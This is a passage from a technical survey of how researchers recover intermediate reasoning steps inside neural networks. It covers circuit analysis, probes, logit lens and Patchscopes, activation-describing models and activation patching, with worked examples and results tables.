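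For paths longer than that, the network runs the same search from other nodes at the same time, using positions whose own content it doesn't need, such as commas. A comma might hold the stretch A→E→B while the last position holds B→C→G, where G is the goal. The last layers can join the two at B. This is a limited version of the parallel shortcuts that let a shallow network follow a long chain. If this also fails, the network guesses, and its last two layers favour children of the current node that have children of their own.

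To test the backward search, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that should be interchangeable if a hypothesis is right. If layer 3 writes the node two edges above the goal, for instance, its output on one tree should work equally well on any other tree with the same node in that place. When they made such swaps for every head, the network kept close to 100 percent of its performance on paths of up to five edges. On longer paths, the hypothesis still described most of what the first four heads did, but the swaps in the last two layers made the network give wrong answers with high confidence.

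They tested the parallel searches by replacing the activations at the commas and similar positions with those from another tree. This made no difference on paths of up to four edges and very little at five, but had a large effect on longer ones, as the account predicts. The stored stretches were only part of the influence on those longer paths, and some of the rest came from the guessing rule.

The analysis gives a detailed and well-tested account of how the network reasons in several steps on short paths, but for long paths it only lists mechanisms that contribute, without a precise rule for how they combine. The network's method changes after five edges, which cannot be inferred from its accuracy of 99.7 percent. The analysis also covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upwards, although the network had trained on edges in random order.

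### A two-hop circuit that forms late in training

In the tree task, the prompt supplies all the facts, but a two-hop question such as the one about Dallas relies on facts stored in the weights. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, built an artificial version of the two-hop task with 2,000 invented entities and 40,000 facts about them. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts and on many two-hop questions built from 95 percent of them. The other 5 percent appeared in training only as single facts.

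After about 14,000 training steps, the network got over 99 percent of its training examples right, but at most 9.2 percent of new two-hop questions about facts it had seen in combination. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it got almost all of those new questions right. On questions built from the other 5 percent of facts, its accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit by copying activations between runs to see which ones changed the answer. They also used the logit lens, which puts an intermediate residual vector directly through the unembedding matrix to see which token scores highest. The lower layers look up the first fact, and by layer 5 the bridge entity is present at the position of the first relation. The upper layers then use the bridge entity to look up the second fact.

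The bridge entity could be decoded at layer 5 even before the late jump in accuracy, but changing it had very little effect on the answer. At that stage the network had probably memorised whole questions with their answers. During the jump, the link from the bridge entity to the answer grew much stronger. A researcher who only decoded the activations would have found the intermediate step before and after the jump, and could have wrongly concluded that the network had always used it.

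Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much each solution has to store. Memorising requires storing every two-hop answer, whereas the circuit needs to store each single fact at most twice, once in the lower layers and once in the upper layers. They trained with weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights and so favours the solution that stores less. Consistent with this explanation, the jump came sooner when the training data contained more two-hop questions for each single fact.

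The two copies also explain why the network failed on the remaining 5 percent. It had stored those facts in its lower layers, where it needed them to answer single questions. But no training question had used them as a second hop, so the network had not learned to store them in its upper layers too. When a question did use one as a second hop, the network still worked out the bridge entity correctly but had no copy of the second fact in its upper layers to look up.

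The outcome was different for a comparison task, in which the network learned facts such as people's ages and had to determine which of two people was older. It could look up both ages at the same time, in the same lower layers, and compare them in the upper layers. It therefore needed only one copy of each fact, and it succeeded even with facts that had never appeared in a comparison during training.

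Later experiments support this diagnosis. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the two-hop setup and held back the first fact, the second fact or both from the training questions. The network eventually answered correctly when only the first fact had been held back, but failed whenever the second had been. They add that for a single fact, the lower layers produce the answer, so the upper layers only learn to pass it on. When they made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four, so that both stored the same facts, the network succeeded on all the combinations.

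Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, changed the training data but not the network's design. They showed the network each single fact a second time with a placeholder in front, which moved the fact to where the second hop of a two-hop question would be. In a smaller version of the task, with 200 entities, accuracy on the held-back combinations rose from near zero to perfect. It did not rise if only the held-back facts appeared in this format, or if the training data contained no two-hop questions.

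A circuit found in a small network had thus led to a remedy that worked. But a correct answer doesn't prove that the network took both steps. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports related experiments in which extra training examples that map each bridge entity to itself also produced correct answers on unseen combinations, though often through a direct link from subject to answer.

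*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found another case of this in transformers that share weights across layers. One choice of training data produced the usual late jump in accuracy, but the logit lens no longer found the bridge entity in the middle layers. The entity could have been stored in a form that the logit lens misses, but these networks also failed to combine newly learned facts with old ones, which suggests that they lacked the circuit. Networks with the circuit could use a new fact immediately as the first hop, but not as the second.

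The experiments establish how these particular networks work, but not that training on ordinary text builds the same circuit. The order of the steps matches what "Hopping Too Late" reported for pretrained language models. But natural text often contains too few combinations of connected facts to set off the late jump, according to work that Pan and colleagues survey, and the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops. Venuto and Venuto expect that larger models may also spread the steps out more, which would make the steps harder to identify.

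### Tiny networks that remain unexplained

Small networks are not always easy to explain. *AlgZoo*, released by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. The task ARC has studied most is reporting the position of the second-largest number in a list. The networks for this task are recurrent, meaning they read the numbers one at a time and update a small set of neurons after each.

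| Weights | Numbers in list | Neurons | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.99% | full |
| 32 | 3 | 4 | 98.5% | more or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 16 | 95.3% | partial |

ARC sets a stricter standard than the other studies. An explanation has to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy from its weights, without running the network. The estimate should be at least as precise as one made by testing random inputs and counting the mistakes, using the same amount of computing. For an explanation to count as full, ARC also requires that the coincidences in the weights it relies on, measured in bits, not exceed what training can account for.

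The network with ten weights meets this standard. Its possible inputs fall into six regions, and in each region the difference between its two output scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and a₀ and a₁ are positive constants. In four regions, checking which constant is larger is enough to prove that the answer is always right. In the other two, the constants should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,000. This difference should cause about one mistake in 13,000 inputs, which is very close to the measured rate.

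The network with 432 weights has too many regions to go through one by one, so ARC's researchers looked for neurons with a recognisable job and found five. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent, and another tracks how much the most recent number raised that maximum. A third tracks how far the most recent number falls short of the largest so far. The other two do the same as the third, but each ignores one particular earlier number when finding the largest. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC's researchers used this principle to build a network by hand that reaches 99 percent. However, it has 22 neurons, and they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to it. The trained network's other 11 neurons mostly have dense connections, and the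 small errors in the approximate descriptions add up.

Readers of ARC's post have since made some progress. *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model*, a comment on the post, describes four neurons with a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula fitted their activity almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.992, but the commenter only partly understood how the weights produce this behaviour and had not looked at ten of the other neurons. Another reader in the same thread found that removing almost any part of the network badly damaged its accuracy, so little of it could be ignored.

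By Nanda and colleagues' standard, a close fit backed by interventions, findings like these would be a good part of an explanation. ARC's standard may be stricter than an engineer needs to correct one step in a model, but it matters for ruling out rare failures that samples would miss. A reply in the thread asked the second reader to turn the description into an estimate of accuracy by deriving from the weights the patterns they had only observed. The reader's next attempt reduced most of the calculation to ordinary matrix multiplication, but it needed a separate matrix for each of the 90 ways to place the two largest numbers in the list.

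## What probes can decode from a model's activity

When a network is too large to analyze weight by weight, researchers can still record its activations and search them for a suspected intermediate step. They usually use a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from the larger model's activations.

### Training a linear probe

To look for the state in questions like the one about Dallas, a researcher would run the model on prompts about many cities. For each prompt, they would save the residual vector at one layer and one token position and label it with the correct state. They would then fit weights that predict the labels from the vectors, and test those weights on prompts they hadn't used for fitting. The language model's own weights stay fixed.

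A linear probe has the form

p = softmax(Ah + b)

where h is the saved vector, A has one row of weights for each possible answer, and b has one constant for each answer. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Take an activation with only two entries, h = (2, 1), and two possible states, with b set to zero. If the row for Texas is (1, 0.5) and the row for California is (−1, 1), Texas scores 2.5 and California −1, and the probe gives Texas a probability of 97 percent.

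Suppose the finished probe names the right state for 900 of 1,000 held-out prompts, and 300 of those prompts are about cities in Texas. Always answering "Texas" would score 30 percent, well below the probe's 90 percent. But if the same cities appear in the training and test prompts, the probe may have learned only a list of cities and their states. Testing it on new cities rules that out. Even on new cities, the probe may succeed because the embedding table already gives cities in the same state similar vectors, before any layer has run. A better baseline is therefore a second probe trained on the embeddings alone, and only the improvement over it is evidence that the layers computed something.

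### Why an accurate probe can mislead

Because researchers train the probe on the right answers, it can learn to do part of the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an early language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag that stayed the same in all sentences. Because these tags are random, a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

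| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 neurons could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second.

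The right control for a probe depends on which shortcuts the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a written chain of thought will restore the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could predict well from position alone. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, all 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

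*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a probe's success on random labels must come from what the probe itself learns. If it did, the probe should do equally well on any activations. The paper describes a probe that got 74 percent of random tags right, although the paper's other tests had suggested that the probe learned little by itself.

Even when a probe is selective, it doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe decodes. In the artificial two-hop task that Wang and colleagues studied, the bridge entity was already readable when changing it had almost no effect on the answer. A better probe would not have revealed this lack of effect, because the information was present.

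### Reasoning trees read from attention

Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, tried to decode a whole chain of reasoning instead of a single step. They represented the correct solution to each problem as a tree, with the necessary facts as leaves and the conclusions drawn from them higher up. Their probe uses only attention scores, mainly how much the last token attends to each earlier part of the prompt, averaged over the heads in each layer. It first predicts which statements are needed and then, given the correct statements, predicts each one's height in the tree. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier to limit how much the probe itself could learn, since it fits no weights and labels each case like the most similar known cases.

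They compared every result with the same probe on a network with random weights:

score = (result − random result) / (1 − random result)

If the probe reaches 0.9 on the trained network and 0.6 on the random one, its score is 0.75, or 75 percent.

On the simplest task, GPT-2 had to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers, with k from 1 to 8. Before fine-tuning, the model always failed, and the probe's scores for identifying the needed numbers were between 6 and 26 percent. After fine-tuning, the model was right more than 91 percent of the time, and those scores rose to between 77 and 94 percent. The probe's scores for picking the answer from among the needed numbers were 88 to 98 percent. The lower layers attended to the k smallest numbers, and the top layers singled out the k-th smallest.

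Hou and colleagues then removed attention heads from GPT-2. Removing the 10 percent of heads that focused most on numbers of a particular rank greatly reduced accuracy, whereas removing 40 percent of the heads that focused on particular positions made little difference. So GPT-2 needed the heads that carry the tree, but removing heads is a crude test. A stronger test would have changed one step of the tree and checked whether the answer changed to match.

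They made no such intervention on LLaMA 7B, and the results there are less consistent. On ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles in plain English, the score for finding the needed statements fell from 45 percent with four statements in the prompt to 9 percent with 24. Yet the model answered 86 percent of the longer puzzles correctly, so it must have found the relevant statements in a way that this probe hardly detects. On school science questions the same score was about 97 percent, but the model answered only 56 percent of the questions correctly. Among the logic puzzles, groups of examples with higher scores for the order of the steps tended to have more correct answers, with a correlation of 0.71. That is consistent with the model following the tree, but puzzles that are easy for other reasons could produce the same correlation.

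The trees were also very small, most with only one inference above the leaves. For ProofWriter, the researchers removed any puzzle with more than one valid tree. A survey of reasoning research, *Beyond Accuracy* (2024), contrasts the single path in this work with a later study of LLaMA 2 7B that found several pathways running at once. Averaging attention over all heads would blur such pathways together. Attention also shows only where information comes from, so even a perfect probe score wouldn't show what the model concluded from the statements it attended to.

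### Planned moves in chess and Sokoban

Board games make good test cases because a planned move is easy to label. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The full engine searches through possible continuations, but the paper uses only the network, a transformer with 109 million weights that picks a move in one forward pass. The network treats each of the 64 squares like a token, so each square has its own residual stream.

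The study used 22,500 chess puzzles, selected from 900,000, that this network solved and a weaker version did not. In each puzzle, the winning line starts with a move by the player, a reply by the opponent and another move by the player. The probe received the network's activations and the square where the first move lands, and predicted where the player's second move would land. It was right 92 percent of the time after layer 12, compared with 15 percent for the same probe on a network with random weights.

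The comparison with the random network shows that the probe can't find the move from just any encoding of the board. But a trained network may represent threats and weaknesses from which a probe could work out a later move that the network itself never considered. The interventions are therefore more important than the probe's 92 percent accuracy. Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations on single squares with those from a slightly altered board. At layer 10, replacing those on the landing square of the later move reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower its probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. No other square had nearly as large an effect, except the altered square and the landing square of the first move. They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the later landing square to the first one. Setting only the head's attention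 score between those two squares to zero had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

These interventions show that the network depends on information from the squares the probe reads. They don't test whether the network uses the move the probe decodes, because nobody replaced that move with a different one to see whether the first move changed accordingly. The puzzles were also chosen to favour look-ahead, and Jenner and colleagues say they have no precise account of how it works. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later examined the same engine and found information about positions up to seven moves ahead and signs that the network considers several lines, though both varied greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override the look-ahead. If so, a probe could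 correctly decode a plan the network has formed, and the network could still play a different move.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, changed the network activity that their probes read. The network had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. It is a recurrent network with three layers that updates its internal state three times before each move. The state has 32 numbers for each square of the board.

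Researchers trained one probe to predict whether the player would step onto a given square later in the game, and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square, and in which direction. The labels came from the rest of each game. With five possible answers and 32 inputs, each probe had only 160 weights, yet both did far better than probes trained on the board itself. The predictions for all the squares together formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait for five moves before acting, the decoded routes became more accurate, as expected if the network was using the time to improve its plan.

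To test whether these plans guide play, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Each row of the probe's weights is a direction in activation space, so they could add the "never" direction to squares on the short route and the direction for the desired move at the start of the long one. As a control, they added directions of similar length from untrained probes. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route.

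| Layer | Player's route, probe directions | Player's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Writing a different plan into the network with the probe's own directions made the network carry out that plan. This is much stronger evidence than probe accuracy that the network uses the plans the probe decodes. How the network arrives at a plan is less certain. Bush and colleagues think it searches forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, but they base this mainly on examples of decoded plans. They did not derive the search from the weights, which is possible for a network that adds two numbers.

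### The logit lens and Patchscopes

A probe can find only the properties labeled in its training data. If a model reached the answer "Austin" through a step nobody had thought of, a probe for US states would miss it. Other methods describe a model's activations using the model's own vocabulary, so they need no labels.

One is the logit lens, which Wang and colleagues used to look for the bridge entity. For an intermediate vector h, it computes:

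token scores = unembedding matrix × N(h)

Here N is the rescaling that the model applies before it makes a prediction. The method makes sense because every layer adds to the same stream, so the vector at a middle layer is already part of the final sum. The method assumes that the middle layers represent a concept in the same direction that the last layer uses to output the word. Where this is false, the method can miss a step that is present. A variant called the tuned lens fits a correction for each layer, and the Jacobian lens estimates how a change at one layer affects later ones.

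The logit lens has been useful for studying models that reason in a series of vectors instead of written text. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) applied it to a three-step calculation with polynomials. The first intermediate result was readable early in the series and the second only at the end. Copying activations from correct runs into faulty ones supported this order. In some runs, though, the third result was readable without clear evidence of the second.

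These lenses all output single tokens, but many concepts take several. For a prompt that describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, the intermediate step is "black hole", but a lens can show only "black". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces a method that uses such fragments and the prompt to propose complete phrases, then ranks each phrase by how well its representation matches the activation. The paper tests the method on five models with 2,400 prompts that hinted at an intermediate concept without naming it. The right concept was among the top ten for 37 or 55 percent of prompts on average, depending on the lens used.

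This measure is generous because the concept had to make the list at only one of several layers. Many of the misses occurred because the right phrase was not among the method's candidates. When the researchers added it, it reached the top ten for 80 to 99 percent of prompts. Replacing one concept's representation with another's also moved the models' answers in the expected direction, so at least some of what the method decodes affects those answers.

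*Patchscopes* (2024) introduces a more general approach, of which the logit lens is a special case. A researcher takes an activation from one run and inserts it into a second run with a prompt written to make the model describe it. For instance, the prompt might request an explanation of what x is, with the inserted activation replacing the one at "x". The researcher can choose the prompt, position, layer and model for both runs. *Hopping Too Late* used this method on two-hop questions.

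Patchscopes can produce whole phrases, but it assumes that a model can interpret an activation outside its original context, and that the description comes from the activation and not from the model's learned associations. Gong and colleagues cite evidence that familiar word associations can override the information in the activation. For example, a model describing an activation that encodes "Dallas" might add "Texas", even if the original run never computed "Texas".

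### Models trained to describe activations

*Activation Oracles* (2025) trained language models specifically for this job, fine-tuning copies of four models on about a million examples so that they could answer questions about activations in plain language. A user could give such an oracle the activations from the Dallas prompt and ask which U.S. state they represent. Training takes little compute, about 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion weights.

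An activation oracle's answers are hard to interpret, however. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) points out that they come with no sign of certainty, and reports that asking the oracle for a confidence level gives no useful signal. A missing answer is also little evidence that a concept is absent, because, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) notes, an activation may contain a concept that the oracle cannot put into words.

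Oracles need training questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) removes this requirement by training two models together. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other is trained to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

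Some of the descriptions concern intermediate steps, and the researchers checked a few of them. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit before the model wrote the next line, which ended with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit and related words in the description to fit a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

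In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without comment. The descriptions suggested the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate method that traces influence through the network supported this.

These are selected cases. More generally, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions make false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which did not fall with training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. Readers can check claims about the input against the text itself, but they have no such check for claims about a hidden step.

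*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested hidden steps more systematically. Qwen3-8B had to answer competition mathematics problems immediately, with just a number, and a description was generated of its activation at the last token before the answer. Another model judged whether the description mentioned a technique that could plausibly have led to that answer. Descriptions mentioned such techniques more often early in training, then less often as it continued, even though reconstructions of the activation kept improving. This may be because training replaces details of the method with details that are more useful for reconstruction.

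Even a high score on this test would not show that the descriptions were right, because the model may have used a different technique from the plausible one described. The describer is itself a language model, so if it can recover the problem from the activation, it can suggest its own way to solve it. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which several ways of reading activations, including these descriptions, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. A faithful account of the reasoning should improve those predictions.

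The describers can state information that is missing from nearby text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models that others had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word was absent from the prompts but appeared in the descriptions at 14 to 27 percent of token positions. However, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee sensible descriptions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment that started training from deliberately bad guesses, such as that a baking recipe is about dogs. The resulting describer for a small Qwen model allowed almost equally accurate reconstructions, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible.

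The evidence so far doesn't show how often the described steps are correct in general. The descriptions are best used to suggest what to test, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also recommend.

### How much recovery decoding provides

Decoding can support the two weaker kinds of recovery, locating a step and reading it. If a probe identifies Texas from layer 10 onwards, works on new cities and clearly beats a probe on the embeddings, then the name of the state is available in those layers in a simple form. But the model may have worked it out in an earlier layer and stored it in a form the probe can't decode. For the same reason, a failed probe doesn't prove that the model skipped the step.

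Tracing how a network reached its answer requires evidence that later layers use the information a probe decoded. Decoding alone can't provide this, however accurate it is. It also can't recover an algorithm that holds for all inputs, because a probe describes only the activations that someone has collected. The Sokoban study went beyond decoding by using probes to rewrite the network's plan and then observing what the network did.

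## What activation patching shows about causes

Activation patching tests whether a part of a network affects the answer. Researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another and measure how the output changes. This requires no probe, so the result doesn't depend on what a probe has learned. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the technique, including causal tracing and interchange intervention, the usual term in causal abstraction.

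### Three runs and one copied activation

*PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with two prompts. In the first run, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and software saves its activations. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the second prompt, but the software replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one saved from the first run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

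Researchers usually call the run with the behaviour they want to explain the clean run, and the other the corrupted run. They often measure the output as a difference between two token scores, such as the score of "Austin" minus the score of "Sacramento". The normalised effect of a patch is then:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run about Dallas and −2 in the corrupted run about Oakland. If copying one activation from the clean run raises the corrupted run's difference to 1, the effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.5. An effect of 0 means the patch left the difference unchanged, and 1 means it restored the clean run's difference. The effects of separate patches need not add up to 1, so an effect of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the reasoning happens at that spot.

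A patch can reveal only what differs between the two runs. The prompts about Dallas and Oakland both ask for a capital, so the parts of the model that process this request have similar activations in both, and copying them does little. Some successful patches are trivial. Replacing the activation at "Oakland" with the one from "Dallas" before the first layer is the same as changing the word in the prompt. Researchers therefore repeat the patch at every layer and position, and look for the layers where the effect moves from the city's name to the end of the prompt.

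The result also depends on the direction of copying. Suppose two heads each carry "Texas" to the last position, and either is enough for the answer. Copying either head's clean activation into the corrupted run restores "Austin". But copying one head's corrupted activation into the clean run changes nothing, because the other head still supplies "Texas". If the model needs both heads, the results are reversed. The first kind of patch tests whether a part is sufficient, and the second tests whether it is necessary.

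Even a strong effect does not show what the activation represents. If copying an activation from the Oakland run makes the Dallas run output "Sacramento", the activation could represent the city Oakland, the state California, or the capital Sacramento. Copying it into a prompt that asks for the state's largest city would help, since an activation that represents California should make the model output "Los Angeles".

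### Patching single connections

Ordinary patching changes an activation for every later part that reads it, while path patching changes it for only some of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes path patching as an extension to the connections between parts. The method is possible because the residual stream is a sum. To test whether head B uses the output of head A, researchers subtract A's original contribution from B's input and add the one from the other run. Every other part still receives the original. If the answer changes, the change must come from B's use of A's output.

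Testing everything this way takes a lot of compute because each patch needs its own forward pass for each prompt. GPT-3 has 9,216 attention heads, about 4.7 million neurons, and far more connections.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. It uses the gradient, which measures how quickly the output score changes when an activation changes slightly. One backward pass, the calculation that training also uses, gives the gradient for every part. The estimate is:

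estimated effect = gradient × (new activation − old activation)

Estimating a patch's effect from the gradient is a first-order approximation, meaning that it treats the score as a linear function of the activation. Suppose the score is the square of an activation, and a patch moves that activation from 1 to 3. The score rises from 1 to 9, a change of 8. The gradient at 1 is 2 and the activation changes by 2, so the estimate is only 4.

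### Correcting the estimates

Zhang and Wang published a correction in June 2026 that adds a second-order term, half the curvature times the square of the change. In the example, the curvature is 2, so the term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4 and the corrected estimate is exactly 8. For a real network, some error remains. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. The curvature of the patched part was almost uncorrelated with the curvature that mattered, which explains why earlier corrections based on it fell short.

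They compared the estimates with real activation patching. The table gives the average error for the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The name task uses sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, and the fact task tests factual recall. The last column gives the error when they divided the patch into five smaller changes and corrected each.

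| Model and task | First-order | Corrected | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works very well on the names task in two of the models, but a single step made the estimates worse in Pythia, where the patches changed the activations too much for the approximation. On the facts task, which is the closest to a two-hop question, the error stayed at about half the range. A researcher looking for the heads that retrieve the capital of Texas can therefore use the estimates to shortlist heads, but would still need to patch those heads directly.

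A second-order term that is large relative to the first-order estimate can also be a sign that the estimate is inaccurate. In Pythia 410M, flagging the parts where the ratio of the two exceeded 0.3 caught 89 percent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But this flagged 40 percent of all the parts, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

Another remedy is EAP-IG, short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. It scores connections and averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, give the formula:

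score of a connection ≈ (clean − corrupted) × average gradient over m steps

With five steps from 1 to 3, the gradients in the example are 2.8, 3.6, 4.4, 5.2 and 6.0. Their average is 4.4, so the estimate is 8.8, much closer to 8 than the first-order estimate of 4. Averaging also helps when the gradient is nearly zero at the starting point but a larger change would have an effect.

EAP-IG can give different circuits on different runs, as Méloux and colleagues found in work that Zhang and Wang cite. One likely reason is that the method keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring connections, so those near the cutoff can easily enter or drop out. Zhao and colleagues kept 4,000 for one model and 10,000 for another, and a different choice would have produced a different circuit. A diagram from a single run is therefore weak evidence about any one connection in it. Researchers can address this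 by treating the circuit as a statistical estimate, repeating the search on fresh samples of prompts and reporting how often each connection recurs.

### Whether models recall and use the middle step

The first patching experiments on two-hop questions in pretrained models made small changes to activations. Yang and colleagues tested LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights on 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They used the logit lens to measure recall of the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, as the probability of the first token of his name at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'".

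The first test changed the song in the prompt. At the best layer, recall of Stevie Wonder was higher with "Superstition" than with another singer's song in 71 percent of cases for the smallest model and 78 percent for the largest. Chance would give 50 percent. The second test nudged the activation in the direction that raised recall fastest, and checked whether the model's output moved closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in 64 percent of cases for the smallest model and 61 percent for the largest. So only the first hop improved with model size.

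Both tests succeeded together in at most 46 percent of cases for the smallest model, where chance would give 25 percent. But with the largest model, 12 of the 52 question types exceeded 64 percent, the rate expected if each hop succeeded 80 percent of the time. Questions about the national anthem of a country identified by its president were one type that did well in all three models.

These figures count only the direction of each change, so an intervention that barely affected the output counts as much as one that changed the answer. They are good evidence that the two hops are linked, but they don't show that the link usually determines the answer. Yang and colleagues also expected other routes to contribute.

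### Second hops that start too late

*Hopping Too Late* investigated why models fail on two-hop questions when they know both facts. The researchers started with 82,020 questions and removed those a model could answer with the subject or the first relation left out, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". For each of six models, they then compared the questions it answered correctly with those where it knew both facts but failed to combine them.

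Researchers used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which the model's own description of an activation included the bridge entity. They also blocked attention from the last position to the subject, seven layers at a time, to see whether the answer changed. Using this test and two ways of decoding activations, they detected information passing between the subject and the last position in 78 to 97 percent of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers.

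If the model identifies John Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his spouse. The researchers tested this idea with back-patching. They saved an activation from a later layer, then ran the model again and inserted the activation at the same position in an earlier layer, so that it went through the layers in between a second time. The table shows the average layer at which the bridge entity first became readable and the share of failures that back-patching at the last position could fix.

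| Model | Layers | Failures tested | Bridge readable, correct answers | Bridge readable, failures | Failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 351 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 413 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 371 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 595 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 202 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 372 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 62% |

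The repairs show that many of these models could find the right answer when they had more layers. But a question counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, so some successes may be luck. The delay is also inconsistent, since the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures than in the successes for two of the six models. A late first hop probably explains some failures, but this evidence can't show how many.

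### Answers that appear before the middle step

The study also supported the simple view that early layers find the bridge entity and later layers find the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues challenged this view in *Layer-Order Inversion* (January 2026), using questions of up to four hops. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B, using questions the models answered correctly both as a whole and hop by hop.

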